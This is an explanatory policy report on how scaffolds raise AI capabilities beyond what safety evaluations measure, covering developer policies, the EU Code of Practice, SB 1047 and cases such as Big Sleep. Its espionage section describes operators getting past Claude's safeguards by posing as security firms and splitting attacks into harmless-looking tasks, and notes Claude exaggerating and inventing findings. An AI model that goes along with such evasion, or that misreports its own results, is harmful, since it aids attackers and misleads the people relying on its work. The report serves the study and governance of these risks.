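A moderate gain on longer tasks can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent solves all the tasks that take a person one to four minutes, and 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the next four levels. L is then 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold raised the last two success rates to 70% and 40%, L would increase by 0.5 and the horizon would double.

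In 2024, METR considered a model with a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if its developer scaled up training fourfold. METR could set this limit without finding the best scaffold because one-hour tasks are so far from dangerous ones. Recent models appear to have passed the limit. AISI estimates that the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours, even at an 80% success rate and with a small token budget. To argue that such a model lacks a capability, an assessor has to rely much more on the quality of the search for the best scaffold.

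### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's policy used to contain more specific rules on elicitation. According to its changelog, the first version, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer before a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with two general requirements. Testers had to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The company explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

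The same policy required a comprehensive new assessment after either six months of accumulated post-training enhancements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently algorithms use it. The six-month rule meant that progress in elicitation could lead to a retest even without a new training run. It limited how long Anthropic could rely on an old result, though it didn't allow for future scaffolds in advance. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent deadlines left teams less time for thorough tests and better methods.

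Anthropic's review of its first year under the specific rules shows how difficult they were to follow. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its record of policy updates that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. The omissions still add to the elicitation gap, because these techniques were well known and easy to use.

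By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy didn't quantify this safety margin, so the company had to decide how much distance was enough, and an outsider couldn't easily check the decision without knowing what further elicitation might add.

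Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no elicitation requirement in its main text, no numerical margin and no requirement to retest when elicitation improves. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and the evidence about their capabilities.

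These reports give Anthropic a regular chance to reconsider older models, but the policy doesn't require it to retest them with newer scaffolds. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't clearly require an analysis when an outside developer builds a better scaffold for a model already on the market.

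The AI Security Institute suggests retesting a deployed system after significant changes, such as new tools, longer context windows or access to fine-tuning. A developer would know about these changes because it makes them itself. Scaffolds written by customers are harder to track, so a developer that wants to retest in response to them has to monitor public leaderboards and code, or test at regular intervals.

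OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes the more ambitious aim of measuring the "full extent" of a model's capabilities, through evaluations run both during development and before deployment. But the framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. These statements are consistent only if the "full extent" is the goal of the search, not its result. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, OpenAI would then need something besides a low score, such as a margin or repeated tests.

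Some of OpenAI's thresholds explicitly include tools. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Critical threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that people can connect to laboratory equipment. Testing the bare model would be inadequate for either threshold, but neither definition specifies which tools or scaffold testers should use.

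In August 2026, OpenAI reported that, after strong results in preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some work on the model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. This approach relies less on finding the best scaffold, because the doubt left by an incomplete search is enough to justify precautions.

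Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty in February 2026 over whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company concluded that the model had not, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The two companies' responses are not directly comparable because they concerned different capabilities, but both show that developers can respond to doubt about a test result without waiting for a better scaffold to settle it.

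### What developers report doing

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared how eight developers described their elicitation methods. It used measures listed in a European code of practice as its standard. The comparison gives details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but records "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have used such methods without reporting them, but outsiders had no basis for judging how hard they had searched.

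The table summarises what the three other developers reported about models that have since been replaced.

| Developer and model | Attempts, tokens and time | Scaffolds and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts at long virology questions; flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests | Agent scaffolds in tests related to weapons; a code editor and terminal in cybersecurity tests, with automatic summaries on one benchmark |
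| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in cybersecurity tests; repeated attempts in tests of AI self-improvement | Tools in cybersecurity tests; scaffolding "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests; runs of 45 minutes or two hours in machine-learning research tests | Scaffolds with step-by-step reasoning and reflection in cybersecurity, research and deception tests |

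Results from different companies are hard to compare when the companies allow different numbers of attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt and needs only one success to pass, it has a 23% chance of passing with five attempts, 46% with 12, and 92% with 50. An outsider who is told that a model "failed" can't tell how strong that evidence is without knowing the number of attempts.

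Testers can search more widely without increasing total run time by varying the number and length of runs. For machine-learning research, Google DeepMind used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. McFadyen and colleagues found that the best way to divide a budget depends on the task, so trying both divisions reduces the chance that testers will miss an ability because they chose a poor one.

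Anthropic reported that it revised its prompts after analysing failures in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This resembles the central step in METR's guidelines. For some of these tests, Anthropic also used versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. METR lists refusals as an example of spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them.

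According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, didn't specify which evaluations used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts. A reader could therefore learn which methods OpenAI had available, but not whether it used the strongest ones in the test behind a particular threshold decision. To check that decision, an outside team would need the scaffold, budget and number of attempts for each test, and a record of the alternatives the testers tried and rejected.

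## What does the law require a capability assessment to assume?

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this question. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to test a model with state-of-the-art scaffolds and to allow for later improvements by keeping a safety margin, though the code doesn't specify how large. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would also have required some developers to allow for later modifications, including new software around the model. Legislators removed its reference to a margin before passing the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

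The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet those duties. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute used this chapter as its standard when comparing how developers described their elicitation methods.

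### Testing with scaffolds that already exist

The chapter applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build around them. But one of its recitals (opening statements that guide how to read the rest) extends the assessment to "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. It also includes the computing resources available while the model runs.

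Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk that a test misses some of a model's abilities. The appendix's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that providers generally accept. A developer therefore can't justify a weak scaffold just by showing that its competitors use the same one.

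The appendix also sets two minimum requirements:

- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario.
- Testers must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools.

For expected use, signatories have to consider any integration they plan for the model. They also have to consider integrations already used with similar models, if they know about them and can't rule out a similar use of their own model. The duty therefore extends to scaffolds written by other companies. Suppose a developer was assessing a model similar to Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 and knew about AVO, the NVIDIA scaffold that had completed every public ARC-AGI-3 game. If AVO could plausibly help with a dangerous task, the developer would probably have to test its model in an equivalent scaffold.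 A developer that planned to publish its model's weights could hardly rule out someone using the model that way.

Despite the limit to known integrations, a developer that overlooked a well-known public scaffold could still be in breach of the Code, because the separate requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques has no exception for ignorance.

It is less clear how strong a misuse actor the testers have to match. Signatories write the risk scenarios themselves, which gives them considerable influence over the choice of actor. For attempts to break into a company and steal its model, the Code describes one type of attacker in detail. This is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 doesn't apply that definition to elicitation. If a developer did, €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000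 attempts at about $10 a run, the average cost in AISI's March 2026 study.

The Code is more specific about resources for testers. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, close to the month METR assumed in its 2024 protocol. Testing teams must also have enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. METR would classify many of these problems as spurious failures.

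The glossary defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". A strict reader could argue that this range includes the effect of a better scaffold that is likely to appear next year. Even on that reading, testers can't run a scaffold that nobody has written, so any allowance for it has to come from how the developer interprets the test results, which the Code covers in a separate measure.

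### A margin for what comes later

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers, which are capability thresholds in the terms used here. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. When signatories decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that takes into account:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
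- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the chance that safeguards will fail or that someone will get around them.

The first two items each cover part of the scaffold overhang. The first covers gains from scaffolds invented later, and the second covers existing scaffolds that the testers missed. The Code therefore deals with known scaffolds mainly through testing and with future ones through the margin.

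In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 60 and the testers recorded 42, but a public scaffold they hadn't tried would have scored 54 with 10 million tokens. If a relevant misuse actor could pay for that many tokens, a signatory would have to find that scaffold or something equally good, so its test should score about 54. The scaffold that appeared a year later scored 66, and only the margin could allow for it. The model would still pass with a margin of 5 points, because 54 plus 5 is below 60, but it would fail with a margin of 6 or more.

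The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but doesn't specify its size, a formula for calculating it, or the period it must cover. Signatories must explain their choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Code's reference to past accuracy also gives the AI Office a possible basis for questioning a small margin. For example, a margin of 2 points would be hard to defend if outsiders had repeatedly beaten the developer's recorded scores by 10 points within a year.

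Measure 4.2 also requires signatories to act before they proceed if the risks are unacceptable, or if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become so. They might add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, and they must then repeat the assessment. A developer that plans to release a much better scaffold next month could hardly call the resulting gain in capability unforeseeable. The case for counting a scaffold that an unknown outsider might write in two years is much weaker, and the Code doesn't define "soon".

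The measure also requires signatories to make sure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". The possible responses include withdrawing or recalling a model, but neither works for an open-weight model. Its original margin therefore has to cover improvements that the developer of a hosted model could deal with later.

### Monitoring and reassessment after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must monitor a model as long as it remains on the market. They must gather information about its capabilities and its affordances, which include access to tools and computing power. Suggested methods include running public leaderboards, paying people who find faults, and watching software repositories and online forums. A developer that used these methods would have a good chance of noticing a public scaffold such as the one Strands Agents released for ARC-AGI-3. But signatories only have to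 take the suggested methods into account, and no particular one is compulsory.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could build better scaffolds themselves. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

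Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. A developer could write that it would no longer hold if any public scaffold enabled the model to complete half the tasks in a named cybersecurity test. This would make it clear when better scaffolds call for action, while a condition such as "major advances in agent technology" would be much harder to apply.

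The report must also explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and what the developer assumed about its integration into AI systems. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. These details would answer some of the questions that outsiders couldn't resolve from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. But only the AI Office receives the full report, and signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

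Measure 7.6 requires a new report when developments have "materially undermined" the original explanation. A better scaffold could meet this test in several ways:

- One of the conditions in the original report has come true.
- The model's capabilities or affordances have changed materially, for example through additional tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or integrating it into AI systems, in a materially different way.
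- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the original assessment is materially inaccurate.

These conditions don't require any change to the weights, so a scaffold written by an outsider could trigger a new assessment. But the Code doesn't specify how large a gain must be to count as material. Whether a five-point gain matters may depend on how close the model already is to a threshold.

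The deadline depends on who caused the change. If a developer deliberately changes its model, for example by adding a tool, it must finish the reassessment and the new report before it releases the change. If the improvement comes from someone else, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update, so people may be using the stronger system throughout the reassessment.

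Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Each update requires a full reassessment, although they can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. Measure 7.6 lists new tools and extra inference compute as examples of change, so it would be hard to argue that a model's capabilities can't have changed because its weights are the same. The six-month rule stops applying once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable. New scaffolds can still improve an older model, but after that point it will be reassessed only if somebody notices the improvement.

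Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at trigger points that the signatory chooses, such as dates, stages of development or increases in inference compute. These tests don't have to follow Appendix 3.2, so they can use a simple scaffold and could miss the kind of gain that ought to lead to a reassessment. If the tests or the monitoring do reveal a problem, the signatory has to broaden its assessment or start a full one.

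### The exemption for similar models

A developer can avoid some of these duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer then doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or update its report every six months. To count as similarly safe or safer with respect to a particular risk, the model must not create a materially different risk scenario, must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and must have no known differences from it that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

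The benchmark condition is weak if later scaffolds help one model more than the other. The elicitation rules still apply to these tests, which should prevent a comparison in a crude scaffold, but a short test may not show how the models perform on long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that as token budgets grew, newer models' scores on cybersecurity tasks rose faster than older models' scores. Two models could therefore get the same score on a quick test and very different scores with 50 million tokens. Under the Code, signatories must allow for uncertainty in the comparison with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code again gives no number.

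The choice of reference model can add to the problem, because that model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can qualify if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. If a new scaffold later shows that the reference model is more dangerous than people thought, the model can lose its status. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped on its own model.

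### Who has to follow the Code

Model providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

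Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all the provisions described above. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba don't appear on the Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute recorded elicitation methods as "Not Mentioned" for five companies, these four and xAI. A provider that hasn't signed can meet its legal duties in other ways, but it hasn't committed to the specific rules in Appendix 3.2 or Measure 4.1.

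The obligations took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission could in principle use its access to a model to test whether a developer's result holds in a stronger scaffold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations for advanced AI beyond Europe.

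### How California's SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dealt with later scaffolds more directly than the European Code does. It defined "posttraining modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means after training. Its examples included two things a scaffold does, giving the model access to tools and "combining the model with, or integrating it into, other software".

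The bill required developers of the largest models to decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Developers had to account for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

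A developer that couldn't make this determination could still train and release a model, but it had to follow a longer set of rules on security, testing and safeguards. The margin therefore affected which models were exempt from those rules. In the invented example, the model would probably not have been exempt, because its score of 54 was close to the threshold of 60 even before any allowance for a better scaffold.

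The bill also treated modifications that experts could demonstrate separately from those that were only possible. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to reveal it. Developers without a positive determination had to write a safety protocol describing how their tests included such experts' work and how they allowed for other possible modifications and for the safety margin. The European approach is similar in that it tests with known methods and keeps a margin for unknown ones.

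Developers had some protection if their predictions were wrong. Under the first version, a determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of certain expert bodies, had already identified it by the time of release. The bill didn't specify whether a weakness nobody had identified could also count. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a later version that also protected developers who made an error in good faith. They had to report the error within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until they met the bill's other requirements.

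The wording then changed in several stages:

| Version | What the developer had to do | Later modifications | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Determine whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Account for the possibility | "Reasonable" margin |
| April 2024 | Could make the same finding to claim an exemption | Account for the possibility | "Reasonable" margin |
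| 5 June 2024 | Could claim the exemption by providing reasonable assurance | Account for the possibility | "Reasonable" margin |
| Passed in August 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | Describe how tests assess the risks | No mention |

In April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The bill now allowed developers to consider whether they qualified, rather than requiring them to. The definition still included the margin and the possibility of later modifications.

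The June version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. This standard was easier to meet, since no developer can show that a model would fail in every possible scaffold.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed removing the exemption. The committee said its amendments would clarify and strengthen the bill. Every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks, and none could avoid the main duties by showing in advance that the model was safe. But the exemption also contained the bill's main requirement for a safety margin.

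In August, Wiener amended the bill again. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says the changes came out of discussions with industry, academic and open-source groups, and were meant to address their concerns while keeping advanced AI safe. The California Legislature's final text, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that depends more on how a developer behaves than on what it can prove about a model. Developers had to describe in detail how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, but the text no longer mentioned a margin.

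The bill still covered scaffolds. It counted a copy of a model combined with other software as a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks. Someone who only wrote a scaffold would not have become a "developer", because that term covered people who trained a model or fine-tuned one on a large scale. The original developer would therefore have had to consider software written by other people. One exception covered harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model hadn't materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.

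The final version also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards and their models' capabilities every year, and to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. A yearly review could have taken new scaffolds into account without anyone having to predict them. The final version therefore relied more than the first on checks after release, and less on an allowance made beforehand.

None of this became law, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), he then set up a working group to design a policy framework for the most advanced models. In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill on large developers, SB 53, which passed the Senate 37 to 0.

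The history of SB 1047 suggests what to look for in later state measures, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A law could cover scaffolds in principle but have little effect on them if it let each developer choose the tests, the margin and the date of reassessment. The relevant provisions are therefore those that define a modification, set a standard for elicitation, require a margin, or specify an event or date that triggers a new assessment.

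### Why training-compute thresholds miss scaffolds

Both the AI Act and SB 1047 use training compute to help decide which models face the strictest duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and later versions added a minimum cost of $100 million.

A scaffold can't move a model across a training-compute threshold, because it adds no training compute and the threshold doesn't count inference compute. Better scaffolds raised the SWE-bench Lite score of one version of GPT-4 from under 3% to 28% without changing its training compute.

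Compute-equivalent gain gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fifth of the AI Act's threshold. If a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on some benchmark, the model will score there like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, but the legal presumption still won't apply.

This is mainly a problem for models below the threshold. A model above it already faces a capability assessment, which in Europe must consider scaffolds. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute is only a convenient way to identify such models. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code wrote that they had expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They accepted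 that the 10²⁵ compute threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but warned that it could soon stop working as intended.

California's Assembly committee had similar doubts about SB 1047. It thought that better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations capable of critical harm, while one trained with 10²⁶ might turn out to be harmless. It also questioned the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reported that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, the original training used about 65 million times as many tokens as the fine-tuning.

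The committee's solution was to let a state body revise the compute thresholds from 2027. A lower threshold would have brought more models under the bill, including some that might later become dangerous in a better scaffold. But building that scaffold would still not have changed whether a model met the threshold.

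## What are the arguments for and against assuming scaffolds that do not exist yet?

The argument for assuming future scaffolds is strongest when a developer can't take a model back. If people reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can test it again when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the result is bad. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can no longer restrict access, so the original assessment has to cover scaffolds that people build years later. The main difficulty is that nobody can test a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, so a rule requiring developers to assume one has to base its limits on something other than tests of that scaffold.

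### Why better scaffolds are likely to appear

Scaffolds are cheap compared with models, because building one doesn't require a large training run and copying a published one costs almost nothing. Goemans and colleagues accept that complicated scaffolds take expertise and inference compute to build and test. But they cite several outside teams that have built systems to find software vulnerabilities automatically, and say that even actors with few resources have done so.

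But a cheap new scaffold isn't necessarily a better one. The 35 releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested brought no significant improvement. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some techniques are "one time gains". For example, taking a majority vote among several answers is an obvious idea, and there may be no much better way to choose between them. They see more room for improvement in tools and agent designs. Low cost therefore makes new scaffolds very likely, but it is weak evidence of how much they will add to a model's capabilities.

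The more people search for better scaffolds, the more likely it is that someone will find one. By July 2025, 71 organisations and individuals had submitted results to the SWE-bench leaderboards. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of finding a much better scaffold, the chance of at least one succeeding within a year would be 1 − 0.98^71, or about 76%. Attackers are searching too. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google tracked one group using a customised version of an open-source scaffold to scan organisations across Asia, and that suspected espionage groups have experimented with their own scaffolds.

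That calculation probably exaggerates the chance of a breakthrough, because teams read the same papers and copy one another's code. If the 71 teams were exploring only ten separate ideas, each with a 2% chance, the figure would fall to about 18%.

Developers also can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A specialist may know which tools and steps a task in their field needs when the developer's testers don't. A developer could reply that it only has to foresee uses that lead to the harms its thresholds cover, and that it can hire specialists in those areas. This is a good reply when specialists already know the method, since the developer could then test it today, but a weaker one when outsiders later invent a method that no specialist had thought of.

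The remaining argument is that if a later scaffold makes an open-weight model dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The scaffold would add little to what attackers can already do if newer models were more capable by then and just as easy to misuse. But if those newer models are hosted and have effective safeguards, an older open-weight model in a good scaffold could still be more useful to an attacker.

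### Big Sleep and its forerunner

Google's search for software vulnerabilities is a well-documented example of how scaffolds extend what people can use a model for. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, described a scaffold called Naptime and tested it on a security benchmark that Meta had published earlier that year. Meta's test gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for one input that would break it, without letting the model use tools or write out any reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that the models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

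Naptime let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and automatically checked whether each solution worked. The table shows average scores, out of 1.00, on tasks involving a common memory error called a buffer overflow.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
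| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts don't explain the result for GPT-4 Turbo. A single attempt in Naptime, with at most 16 steps, scored far higher than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, although each step may have used more tokens. The gains were smaller on a second set of memory errors. After Glazunov and Brand removed an accidental shortcut from those tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime, compared with 0.32 with Meta's prompt and better crash detection.

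Naptime then became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. The agent's first test failed because the team's setup lacked a required component. After receiving the error message, the agent looked for a built-in alternative, wrote a new test and crashed the program. The developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release.

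Google's researchers believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Team Atlanta had already found a less serious flaw in SQLite during a competition. Google's researchers also tried to find their flaw by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs), but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer written for a specific target would probably be at least as effective.

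Big Sleep is better evidence that scaffolds can open up new uses than that they surprise developers. Google's own staff built it, and work on Naptime began in mid-2023, before Meta published its benchmark. Agents with tools were already a known technique. A tester who relied on Meta's prompt would have missed a method available at the time, so most of the difference between 0.20 and 1.00 is part of the elicitation gap.

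### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for what it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the group targeted about 30 organisations and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each operation into small technical tasks, assigned them to copies of Claude and tracked progress over several days. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

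The group's scaffold used Claude Code, which was designed for programming, in an espionage operation. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic describes the group's custom software as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities", and expects similar methods to spread because the parts are easy to obtain. The campaign supports the claim that a capable group can build a powerful scaffold from existing pieces.

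The campaign doesn't show that a capability assessment had wrongly placed Claude below a threshold. Anthropic had already seen cyber capabilities double over six months in its evaluations and warned that models were becoming useful for attacks. It published no comparison between the group's scaffold and a simpler one, so the scaffold's contribution is unknown.

Some of the group's success also came from getting around safeguards. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies, and each small task looked harmless on its own. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so persuading it to comply doesn't increase its capability. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. The group was well resourced, so the case is only indirect evidence of what an amateur could do.

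### Objections to assuming future scaffolds

A scaffold can only work with what the model produces. The same version of Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.80 over 20 attempts but GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 0.02. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex scaffold, because it has to get a series of tool calls right. If so, some models are too weak for any plausible scaffold to make them dangerous, and an allowance for future scaffolds would burden their developers without reducing risk.

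A model's limit is real but hard to locate. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 in Naptime after 20 attempts, which looked like the limit of a small model. Glazunov and Brand then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, and the score rose to as much as 0.72. A tester who stopped at 0.26 would have wrongly blamed the model for a low score caused by the prompt.

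Goemans and colleagues argue that even if frontier models set the upper limit on capability, scaffolds and extra computation can make cheaper and more widely available models more capable, so more people become able to cause harm. They also suggest that basic tools add less as models improve, while complex scaffolds may add more. Results from experiments on recent models are too mixed to confirm either trend.

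Another objection is that a duty to allow for future scaffolds has no clear limit. Testers can't measure a scaffold that doesn't exist, so they have to guess its effect. If a developer assumes a 5-point improvement, a critic can always imagine a scaffold that would add 20. If the assumed improvement were large enough, every model would be above every threshold.

A rule can limit which future scaffolds an assessment must consider by specifying an actor, a budget and a period. Assessors might then ask what ten professionals with €1 million could achieve within a year, which is a much narrower question than what any future scaffold could do. They can use past improvements to estimate the answer. That estimate may still be inaccurate, and few studies follow one model for long enough to provide the necessary data.

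False alarms also do harm. Suppose an allowance holds back ten models that tested below a threshold, and later scaffolds would have taken only two of them above it. The other eight were delayed needlessly. With these invented numbers, the allowance is worthwhile only if releasing one of the two dangerous models would, on average, do more than four times as much harm as a needless delay.

Holding back a model because of scaffolds that might be built later can also harm defenders. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a scaffold that Google's security company Mandiant uses to check source code. Its agents propose possible flaws and challenge one another's conclusions, and human consultants then reproduce every confirmed flaw. During an investigation into stolen code, Mandiant found more than 100 serious vulnerabilities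 in two days. Holding back a model that could improve such a scaffold would leave some flaws open for longer.

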